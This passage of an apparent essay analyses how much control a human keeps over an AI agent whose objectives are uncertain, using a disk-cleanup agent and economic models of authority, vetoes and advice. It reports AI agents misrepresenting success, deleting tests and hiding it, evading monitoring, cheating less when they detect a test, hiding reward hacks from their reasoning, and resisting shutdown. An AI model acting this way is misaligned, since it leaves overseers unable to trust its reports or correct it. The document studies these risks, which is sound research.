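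Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only with probability p. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 0.70, against 0.30 for going left. If the experimenters change q to 0.1 and let the mouse learn this from repeated trials, the two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It should also go left if they keep q at 0.9 but make the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because a mouse that tries to go left will then usually slide right. A mouse that merely likes going right, as the CoinRun agent did, won't change in either case.

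A thermostat fails the test because it doesn't change its rule when its actions have different effects. If somebody swaps the heater for a unit that cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues do count a thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because designers who had known about the swap would have built a different thermostat. An ordinary autopilot also fails because its rule is fixed. If a mechanic crosses the control cables so that a command to turn left turns the aircraft right, the autopilot will steer further and further off its heading. An autopilot that measured how the aircraft responded to each command and corrected its rule would pass.

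Language-model agents are harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues say that a program trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent by itself, because it stops adapting when training ends. The numbers that make up a language model usually stay fixed after training too, but a model can read, so one can tell it what has changed. For example, the administrator might tell the disk agent that the delete command on this server only moves files to a recycling folder on the same disk. If the agent responds by emptying that folder as well, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do without retraining. The reward-seeking experiments on o3 came close to this test, since changing what a model believed its grader would reward also changed its behaviour.

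The causal test can also separate a goal from a means to it, because an agent stops pursuing a means that no longer leads to its goal. The administrator could tell the disk agent that the server now runs from a new disk and nothing uses the old one. An agent whose objective is a healthy server then has no reason to keep clearing the old disk, but one whose objective is free space on that disk will continue.

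However, the answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves out the real objective, whatever leads to it will look like the objective. An administrator who records free space, but not the score that a grader gives the agent, may conclude that free space is the agent's objective when the objective is the score.

### How hard do models try?

An agent can fail because it lacks ability or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures of goal-directedness mostly measured performance, which mixes the two up. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal:

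GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score it would get if it fully used its abilities. A GD of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Averaging n measurements divides the error by √n, so the error for an 8 cm block is about 0.8 cm with one measurement and 0.2 cm with 16. To find R*, the researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates that accurate. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill is good enough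 for 17 cm, and it actually builds 16 cm, its GD is 1/2.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the spring of 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on this task, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the result was uncertain. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its abilities.

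The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a real property. But it covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have also trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and a model pursuing those aims would score badly. A low score can therefore mean a weak goal or a competing one. The models tested are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the results of their own actions.

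Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for competing goals more directly. They had a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate mazes drawn in text. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which is consistent with the model heading for the goal without a bias towards any direction. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

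The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When another maze had two equally good routes with a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. Similarly, a disk agent might target a folder called "temp" that is irrelevant to its task.

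A second program, trained to read the model's internal activity, reconstructed where the model placed itself and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this reconstructed map, which suggests that many of the failures came from a wrong picture of the maze rather than a weak goal. The figure is probably too high, because the maps were blurry enough to make some bad moves look good by chance. Altering the activity in a single layer of the model did not change its moves, so it isn't clear that the model used this map to choose them. Similar programs could read the model's next move correctly up to 66% of the time, but its next five moves only about 7% of the time. Guessing would give 25% and 0.1%, so the model seemed to plan ahead, though perhaps not very far.

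### What models choose when nobody chooses for them

In all these tests, the researchers set the goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let the models choose their own goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. The models played an alchemy game with six potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose a potion, picked ingredients in order and found out whether the recipe was right. Each recipe had either two or four ingredients. At the end, players took a surprise test on all the recipes. Molinaro and colleagues ran the game 50 times with each of five models and compared the results with those of 175 people.

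| Player | Chose the same potion as on the previous turn | Right recipe during the game | Right recipe in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game. This wasn't a mistake, since nobody had asked it to learn the others, and the objective "get the recipe right" predicts its behaviour very well. Finding an objective that fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much harder. In every run, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list, and it kept choosing that potion although it hardly ever got the recipe right. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game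 the same, the model's success rate rose from 7% to 45%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like a person than the other models did, although its results varied less than people's. Letting GPT-5 reason step by step barely changed its choices, and telling models to act like the human participants had little effect overall. Models evidently differ a lot in how they choose goals, and a change of theme can strongly affect at least one of them. The game differs greatly from real work, but an administrator who lets an agent decide what to tidy next relies on the same kind of choice.

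### Errors that don't add up to a goal

The way models fail also counts against stable goals. *The Hot Mess of AI*, which splits a model's error into bias and variance, defines incoherence as variance's share of the total:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

If an administrator wants 50 GB deleted, an agent that deletes 80 GB every time has an incoherence of 0, while one that deletes either 80 GB or 20 GB at random has an incoherence of 1.

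The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open-weight Qwen3 models the same tasks, usually at least 30 times each. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could have explained this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

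Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that making models bigger did not reliably reduce their incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so they seem to have learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that incoherence increasingly dominates models' failures as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer.

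They suggest two reasons. The first is that very few of the possible systems that act over time pursue one fixed goal, so it takes a lot of training to produce one that does. The second is that small errors build up over a series of actions unless something corrects them. One correction is to average several attempts, which divides the variance by the number of attempts. This works well for exam questions, but an agent managing a disk can't repeatedly delete the same folder and average the results.

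The definition of incoherence has drawn most of the criticism. Because incoherence is variance's share of the error, it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, so its incoherence is 40%. A new model with a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 15 has an incoherence of 75%, although its total error is a fifth as large and it varies much less. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that people don't normally use "incoherence" this way, and that the experiments don't justify the paper's conclusions about future AI. A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models. A third, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main finding but objects to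 grouping together several kinds of failure that have different causes and fixes.

*The Hot Mess of AI* itself contains a qualification that matters more for proxy objectives. The researchers believed that the training objectives for their tasks were about right. Where they aren't, bias has two parts:

bias = (what the model does − what training rewarded) + (what training rewarded − what people intended)

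As models become more capable, the variance and the first part should shrink, but the second part may not, because a better model only gets closer to whatever training rewarded. The researchers worry that the second part would then make up most of the error. If the supplier had rewarded the disk agent for free space, a more capable version would delete the backups more consistently. The incoherence results are therefore good evidence against the idea that a model will invent its own goal and stick to it, but much weaker evidence against proxy objectives.

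### How good is the evidence for scheming?

In tests, models have acted differently depending on what they expected their overseers to do (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). Some researchers treat such results as evidence of scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute say they think much of the research is too weak to show whether current models can scheme.

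Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and this became famous as a sign of real linguistic ability. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues fault the ape research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, failing to specify what would count as language and interpreting results too generously, and they see the same weaknesses in research on scheming.

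GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Another study reported that models "hack" at chess, but it counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals and treat it as alarming when the model follows the wrong one. A model might waver in the same way, without anyone seeing a threat, if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better.

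Their objection to talk of what models "want" is more fundamental. A model can play many roles, so its behavior in one of them is not evidence of what it wants, just as playing a gangster convincingly is not evidence of how an actor would behave at home.

Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that future models are unlikely to scheme. They point out that reinforcement learning with a badly specified reward often produces unwanted behaviour, that models' training data contain many examples of people scheming, and that agents already set themselves intermediate goals, such as downloading a software library that nobody mentioned.

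Later research answers some of these criticisms. The reward-seeking experiments, for example, included a proper comparison. In Anthropic's four security incidents, nobody had invented a scenario to induce the models to attack real companies. But Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of them, so they don't show scheming either. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* likewise notes that models such as DeepSeek-R1 have a lot of information about how developers train AI and room to plan at length, yet their written reasoning in ordinary training contained no trace of scheming. That is reassuring only if the written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answers, which researchers dispute.

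Comparing a language-model agent to an actor is a fair warning against judging its character by the role it plays, but the agent's actions still have real consequences. An actor who plays a gangster doesn't shoot anybody, whereas an agent with access to a server can delete real files while playing a role. To predict which files it will delete, an administrator needs to know what role the agent is playing and how long it will stay in that role, but not whether there is anybody behind it.

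A system can also influence people on purpose without having a secret plan. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, discusses a system that recommends content and tries to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. An earlier paper led by Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, had judged this design safe because the system would gain nothing from changing users' real opinions. But developers would normally build the user model from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people's reactions changed, the predictions would change too, and so would the recommendations. By the causal test, such a system may be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, which comes close to strategic behaviour but is much less than scheming.

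### What survives without stable goals

Suppose the sceptics are right that a language-model agent has no lasting goals, only objectives that it picks up from its instructions and surroundings and may drop when these change. Most of the argument against relying on levels of automation still holds. A level still doesn't specify what the machine is trying to achieve, and the supplier would find it harder to provide that information. The supplier could identify a fixed objective and write it in the disk agent's manual, but no single entry will be right if the objective depends on the wording of the request or the names of the folders.

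An agent that misreads intent can do harm even if its objective lasts only as long as the task. Claude Opus 4.7 misunderstood what it was authorised to do for part of one session, and in that time it broke into a real company's system. An agent can also pursue a proxy objective without having a lasting goal, because training can make it inclined to pass the tests in every new session, even if nothing else carries over between sessions. Some strategic behaviour is just as brief, since an agent can rename a backup folder and get the deletion approved within minutes.

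The argument's longest-range worry is that an agent might behave perfectly at level 5 for six months so that the administrator would move it up to level 7. The agent would need to have the same objective at the end of the six months as at the beginning. The evidence on incoherence and on freely chosen goals makes that less plausible for the models in these studies, though it doesn't rule it out for later ones.

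If many of an agent's errors are random, the traditional approach also regains some of its value. Random errors are as likely when the administrator is checking as when she isn't, so she can trust a fair sample. Approval works better too, because the agent isn't choosing its words to get past her. It is then reasonable to measure reliability, one of the criteria Parasuraman and colleagues proposed.

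Long tasks remain a problem even so. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of going astray at each step, and nothing brings it back, the chance that it has gone astray after 200 steps is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At level 7 the administrator would hear about this only afterwards. She also has to be careful about assuming that an agent that has been reliable at one task will be reliable at another, given how much Claude Sonnet 4.5's results changed when potions became acrobatic moves. A month of faultless work on log files is decent evidence that the agent will handle more log files well, but much weaker evidence that it will do the same with the payroll folder.

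## What is human authority worth when the machine's objectives are uncertain?

An administrator who can't be sure what her disk agent is trying to achieve can insist on approving every deletion. How well this protects her depends on how much control the right to decide gives her over what happens. Economists have studied that question for decades, mostly for human bosses and their subordinates.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. This happens because subordinates have better information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but if the subordinate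 knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, she will usually let it stand for fear of choosing something worse.

In their model, the boss learns the facts about the available projects with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If she knows the facts, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only he knows them, he recommends the project he likes best and she accepts. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how well their interests match and equals 1 if they match perfectly. Leaving out the cost of gathering information, she can expect

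EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose the administrator properly investigates one case in five, the agent finds something worth deleting 90% of the time, and α is 0.8. Her expected benefit is 0.2B + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8B, or about 0.78B. She has formal authority over every deletion, but she makes the real choice in only 20% of cases. The agent makes it in 72%, and in the other 8% nothing happens.

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that give a subordinate more control, such as a boss with too much to supervise, an urgent decision, or several bosses who must agree before intervening. They also note that company directors and external members of a thesis jury usually have to rubber-stamp a document if they get involved only when it arrives. An administrator who first learns of a proposed deletion from the approval request is in much the same position.

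However, the model assumes that α is always above 0, so a boss who knows nothing does better to approve a recommendation than to refuse it. That assumption is reasonable for most employees, but not for a machine whose objective is in doubt. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent's α is 0.8, and a 10% chance that it is −10, because the deletions that best serve its objective destroy something valuable. The average α is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.28, so the boss should refuse everything she hasn't investigated, although the agent is probably fine. She then has full control, but her expected benefit falls to 0.2B, about a quarter of what it was with an agent she could trust.

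### Where the objective enters the scale

At levels 2 to 5 of the ten-level scale, the person has all the formal authority. The machine's objective can still shape the outcome at each of these levels, because the machine prepares the decision that the person makes.

| Level | What the machine chooses | What an agent pursuing free space might do | What the administrator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
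| 2 to 4 | The options she sees | List only deletions, with the largest first | Choose something else, if she can think of it |
| 5 | What the request says | Bundle the payroll folder with 36 obsolete ones | Refuse before anything happens |
| 6 | What the notice says and when the clock starts | Send the same bundle while she is in a meeting | Refuse, if she reads the notice in time |
| 7 to 9 | What the report contains and, at level 9, whether there is one | Report the space it freed but not what it deleted | Restore the files, if she finds out and a copy exists |

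Level 2 is riskier than it looks because, although the machine lays out the full set of options, somebody has to decide what counts as an option. An agent whose objective is free disk space may list forty folders that a user could delete and never mention that a larger disk would cost less than the time she spends choosing is worth. The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model has similar power, because he chooses which of the projects he has investigated to tell his boss about.

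At level 7, the machine must always tell the person what it did, but it still has discretion over how to describe it. A report such as "freed 200 GB by removing inactive folders" can be accurate and still leave out something she needs to know. At level 8, the machine reports only when asked, so she has to know enough to ask the right question. If she stops trusting the machine and wants to return it to level 5, much of her evidence will come from the machine itself.

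### What a veto guarantees

Even if the administrator understands every request and has as long as she likes to consider it, the agent can have a great deal of power over her because it makes the proposals. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows why with a model of local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. If the voters reject it, they get a fallback set by law. In Oregon, the fallback for a school district depended on what the district had spent in 1916, with 6% added for each year since. Nobody else can put a budget on the ballot, so the voters have to choose between the official's proposal and the fallback, even if they would prefer a different budget.

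The same reasoning applies to one administrator and one agent. Suppose the administrator would delete 400 GB if she knew all the facts, and the agent wants to delete 700 GB. She prefers whichever outcome is closer to 400 GB, and if she vetoes the agent's proposal, nothing is deleted. When the agent proposes 700 GB, she accepts, because that is 300 GB from the amount she would choose, while deleting nothing is 400 GB from it. The agent gets exactly what it wants, even though its proposal is honest and her veto is absolute.

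In general, if the fallback is at a distance d from her ideal, she will accept any proposal up to a distance d. If the agent's own ideal is at a distance m on the other side, it will propose

min(m, d)

which means whichever of the two is smaller.

| Fallback | What the agent wants | What it proposes | Her distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
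| 0 | 3 | No change | 0 |

The table assumes that she accepts if she is indifferent, as Romer and Rosenthal's voters do. Their official always wants to spend as much as possible, like the agent in the second row, and that agent leaves her no better off than if she had refused. The veto protects her well only when refusing would do her little harm. An administrator can turn down proposals all week if she has plenty of spare disk space, but not if her server will crash tonight.

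This gives an agent a reason to wait, which it could do without lying. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and the official can't change it, but a disk agent can often influence how bad the fallback is. If the agent raises the matter on Monday, when she would want only 100 GB gone, the fallback is −1 and the agent can get at most 1. By Friday the fallback is −4 and the agent can get 3.

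Romer and Rosenthal also conclude that a large majority of voters may be better off if the official can impose some taxes without asking them, a result they call "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". If every tax needs voters' approval, the fallback is no spending at all, and the official can use the threat of closed schools to pass a very large budget. By the same logic, the administrator might gain control by giving up part of her veto. If she lets the agent delete 300 GB of old logs automatically, the fallback moves from −4 to −1, and the most the agent can get from her falls from 3 to 1. Her remaining veto is worth more even though the system is more automated.

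She could also reject the 700 GB deletion and order one of 400 GB instead. This would remove all of the agent's power, which comes from being the only one that makes proposals. But she would have to know that 400 GB was the right amount and which files to delete, and she probably uses an agent because she doesn't know either.

The model also assumes that voters know what they are voting on. Suppose the request for 700 GB might include the only backups, which would put its true position at 20, and let p be the probability that it does. Refusing leaves her at a distance of 4. Accepting leaves her at an average distance of

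3(1 − p) + 20p

Accepting and refusing are equally good when the risk, p, is 1/17, or about 6%. If she thinks the risk is higher, she should refuse, and will usually be left with a full disk needlessly. If she thinks it is lower, she should accept, and will occasionally lose the backups. She can always keep the status quo by refusing, but her veto protects her from a worse outcome only if she can recognise which proposals would lead to one.

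### Taking advice or handing over the decision

An administrator who keeps the decision for herself still wants to use what the agent knows. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a well-informed adviser who wants something slightly different from the person who decides. They find that the adviser's message reveals only which part of a range the truth lies in.

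Suppose the right share of the disk to clear, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent knows θ. If the administrator clears a share a, her loss is (a − θ)². The agent's ideal share is θ + b, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². Both know the bias b.

Let b be 0.05. She can't trust an exact figure from the agent, because it would report 0.05 too much. Subtracting 0.05 doesn't help, because the agent would expect this and add another 0.05. But vague messages such as "a little", "a fair amount" and "a lot" can still work, because exaggerating would mean jumping to a figure much higher than the agent wants.

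Each message covers an interval of possible values, and when she hears it, she chooses the midpoint. At a boundary x between two messages, the agent must be indifferent between them, so the share it wants, x + b, must be halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length l and the upper one length L, the midpoints are x − l/2 and x + L/2, and the point halfway between them is x + (L − l)/4. Therefore

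L = l + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N messages and the shortest interval has length w, the lengths add up to

Nw + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since w must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. With b = 0.05, N(N − 1) must be less than 10, so there can be at most three messages. Their intervals have lengths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. The truth falls in an interval of length L with probability L, and choosing the midpoint then gives an average squared error of L²/12. Her expected loss is

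(0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³)/12 ≈ 0.016

If she lets the agent decide, it clears 0.05 too much every time, and she loses only 0.05², or 0.0025. Although she knows the agent is biased, she loses less than a sixth as much by handing over the decision as she would by keeping it and asking for advice.

With b = 0.3, even two messages are impossible, because 2 × 0.3 × 2 × 1 is 1.2, which is more than 1. She learns nothing from the agent's advice, so she clears half the disk and loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. She would lose 0.3², or 0.09, if she handed over the decision, so she should keep it. The same is true whenever b is above 1/√12, or about 0.29.

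*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that this pattern is fairly general. A boss does better to delegate to a well-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, provided the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the boss's uncertainty about the facts. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto after delegating typically makes the boss worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A likely reason is that a subordinate who faces a veto tailors proposals to get past it, so they no longer reflect what he knows. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, one division of a company honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them, and another accepts the advice, so the informed division gets its way whichever of them has formal authority.

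These calculations assume that she knows b, which makes the case for putting capable agents on a high level of automation look stronger than it is. Suppose instead that b is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The agent is then very probably perfect, but there is some chance that it always aims to clear the whole disk or more. If she hands over the decision, her average loss is 0.1 × 1² = 0.1, which is worse than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring the agent and clearing half the disk.

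The average bias of this agent is only 0.1. If she knew that b was exactly 0.1, handing over the decision would cost her 0.01. The expected loss from delegating is the average of b², which one can split into two parts:

average of b² = (average b)² + variance of b

The two parts of the loss here are 0.01 and 0.09, so nine tenths of it comes from not knowing which kind of agent she has. If a supplier promised that its agents were only slightly biased on average, she would learn very little.

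Fortunately, she can do better than either hand over the decision or ignore the agent. Suppose she lets it clear any share up to a limit c. When the right share is above c, the agent stops at c whatever its bias, and clears too little. When it is below c, an unbiased agent gets it exactly right, but a biased one still goes up to c. Her expected loss is therefore

[(1 − c)³ + 0.1c³]/3

The loss is smallest when c is about 0.76, where it is about 0.019, less than a fifth of the loss from delegating without a limit. She would get the same result by keeping the decision and following the agent's advice up to 0.76 but no further. The benefit comes from the limit, and here it doesn't matter whether she or the agent has formal authority below it.

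### When the machine takes over

In these models, the machine gets authority only when a person hands it over. Designers of human-centred automation have usually insisted that the human must have final authority. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) challenges that principle.

Their main example is a distracted driver who hasn't braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. The computer can either warn her or brake by itself. A warning prevents the accident with probability

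P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer notices she isn't braking) × P(she reacts in time)

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the last factor. With made-up values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.8, the warning works 74% of the time and automatic braking 93%. However, the computer may detect danger where there is none. A needless warning is annoying and may teach the driver to ignore later ones, but needless emergency braking could cause a car behind to hit her.

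A similar choice arises if she starts to change lanes without seeing a faster car behind. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish "soft" protection, which stiffens the steering wheel but lets her push through, from "hard" protection, which briefly ignores her steering. Only hard protection takes away her authority completely.

The computer in this model can misjudge either the traffic or what the driver is doing. Once it has decided to warn or brake, Inagaki and Sheridan assume that it does so reliably. They sort actions into those that a situation requires, allows or rules out, and don't consider that the computer and the driver might sort them differently. They therefore assume shared goals without saying so. That assumption is harmless for an emergency brake, because the driver doesn't want to crash and the brake has one narrow job that its designers specified in advance.

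Inagaki and Sheridan's model treats a false emergency as an error of judgement, which the computer can make less often by collecting more information before it decides. That assumption would be riskier for a disk agent with permission to act alone in an emergency, such as when a disk will fill up within the hour and the administrator isn't answering. If the agent's objective is to free up space, it benefits from emergencies because only then can it delete files without asking. Better information wouldn't stop it from declaring too many. Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently, but this agent would gain most by finding an emergency whenever it found the administrator away from her desk.

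Their argument is still a reason not to solve the problem by giving the person final authority over every decision. A driver with full authority but only half a second to use it has very little control over the outcome. If a machine has to act within that half second, its objective needs to be right beforehand.

### When training changes the reports

From level 7 upwards, the person's remaining authority depends on what she finds out afterwards. Training can unintentionally make a model's account of its work less complete. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

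Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

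To see how misleading this could be, suppose there are 1,000 hacks at the start of training, of which the model mentions 888 and leaves out 112. If the number of hacks rises by 26%, as those features of the solutions did, there are 1,260 at the end, of which the model now mentions about 801 and leaves out about 459. An overseer who counts only the mentioned hacks will see a 10% drop, although the total has risen by 26% and the number of unmentioned hacks has quadrupled. An overseer who searches for telltale words will see an even larger drop.

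The penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, as it would with any other behaviour, and the model need not have decided to hide anything. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy is sensible, but an administrator who buys an agent can't easily check whether the supplier followed it or made the same mistake without noticing. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when it came out, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

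Agents in ordinary use also send their users misleading reports. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents for the research organisation Transluce. Around 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and around 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One agent was supposed to update a set of tests but deleted one it couldn't get to work. It acknowledged the deletion in its reasoning, then told the user it had converted the tests.

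In that last case, the reasoning was more accurate than the report, so anyone who read the reasoning could have caught the omission. A penalty like the one in Google's training run would tend to remove this evidence. An administrator who relies on agents' reports can do better by also reading their reasoning, but only if nobody has trained the agents to keep such evidence out of it.

### What permissions and measurements secure

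A security engineer might object that the administrator shouldn't rely on what the agent says. If the operating system doesn't let the agent write to the backup folder, the backups survive whether the agent misreads a request, pursues a proxy or behaves strategically. A disk meter that the agent can't alter will show the correct amount of free space whatever the agent says. In this view, worrying about the machine's objective is a distraction from building controls that work for any objective.

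The engineer is right about a good deal. In most of the models above, the machine has power because it alone has the facts or makes the proposals, and good controls can take some of that power away. Permissions turn the administrator's formal authority to forbid an action into effective authority, for any action she can specify in advance. They also reduce the expected loss from uncertainty about the agent's objective. The limit of 0.76, for example, cut her expected loss from 0.1 to 0.019.

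But that limit worked because she knew that a biased agent would try to clear too much, and because the share of the disk was all that mattered. On a real server, the payroll database may take up less than 1 GB, so a limit on gigabytes wouldn't protect it. She can also forbid deletions in the payroll folder, but if the agent may still edit the server's schedule for removing old files, it can have the payroll files deleted by changing a date. Permissions apply to particular actions, so she has to foresee which actions could cause the harm she wants to prevent.

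Permissions also can't make an agent act, so it can still wait until Friday to mention that the disk is filling up, or leave the cheapest solution off its list. Someone also has to decide when to relax them. If the agent asks for access to one more folder because the job requires it, the administrator is again relying on the advice of an agent whose objective she doesn't know. Permissions can also be misconfigured, as Anthropic found when its supposedly isolated tests turned out to have internet access.

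Independent measurements protect a different part of her authority, because they let her make an informed decision without the agent's help. Suppose she has her own estimate of the right share of the disk to clear, with a typical error of 0.1. If she acts on it, her expected loss is about 0.1², or 0.01, roughly half her expected loss from letting the agent act within the best limit. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the measurement raises E, the probability that she knows enough to make the real choice.

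For this, she needs a better measure than free space, which is only a proxy for what she cares about. A nightly check that payroll ran and that a backup can be restored comes much closer. It reveals some kinds of damage whatever the agent was trying to achieve, though perhaps only after the damage is done.

Tests before deployment could warn her earlier, but they are not fully independent of the machine, which may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work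 covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they are right, though, a test can count every instance of cheating correctly and still be a poor guide to what the model will do on a real server. The nightly payroll check doesn't have this problem, because it measures the behaviour that the administrator wants to know about.

An accurate measurement doesn't help if the machine can persuade the person not to believe it. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of tasks, the automatic graders marked a few of its solutions as cheating. The model's explanation of those solutions was so convincing that peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders, but closer inspection showed that the graders were right. The numbers in the explanation differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the code did.

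## When does a machine have reason to accept correction?

A veto works only if the machine waits for it. An agent with enough access to the server could delete files without asking the administrator, or disable the code that requests her approval. Permissions can prevent some of this, but it would be safer if the agent also had a reason of its own to wait. Whether it has one depends largely on how sure it is of what she wants and how often it expects her to be wrong.

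Many objectives give a machine a reason to resist correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a line by co-author Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot with a goal that it can't achieve once it is off has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a robot would instead have an incentive to let people switch it off.

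### The off-switch game

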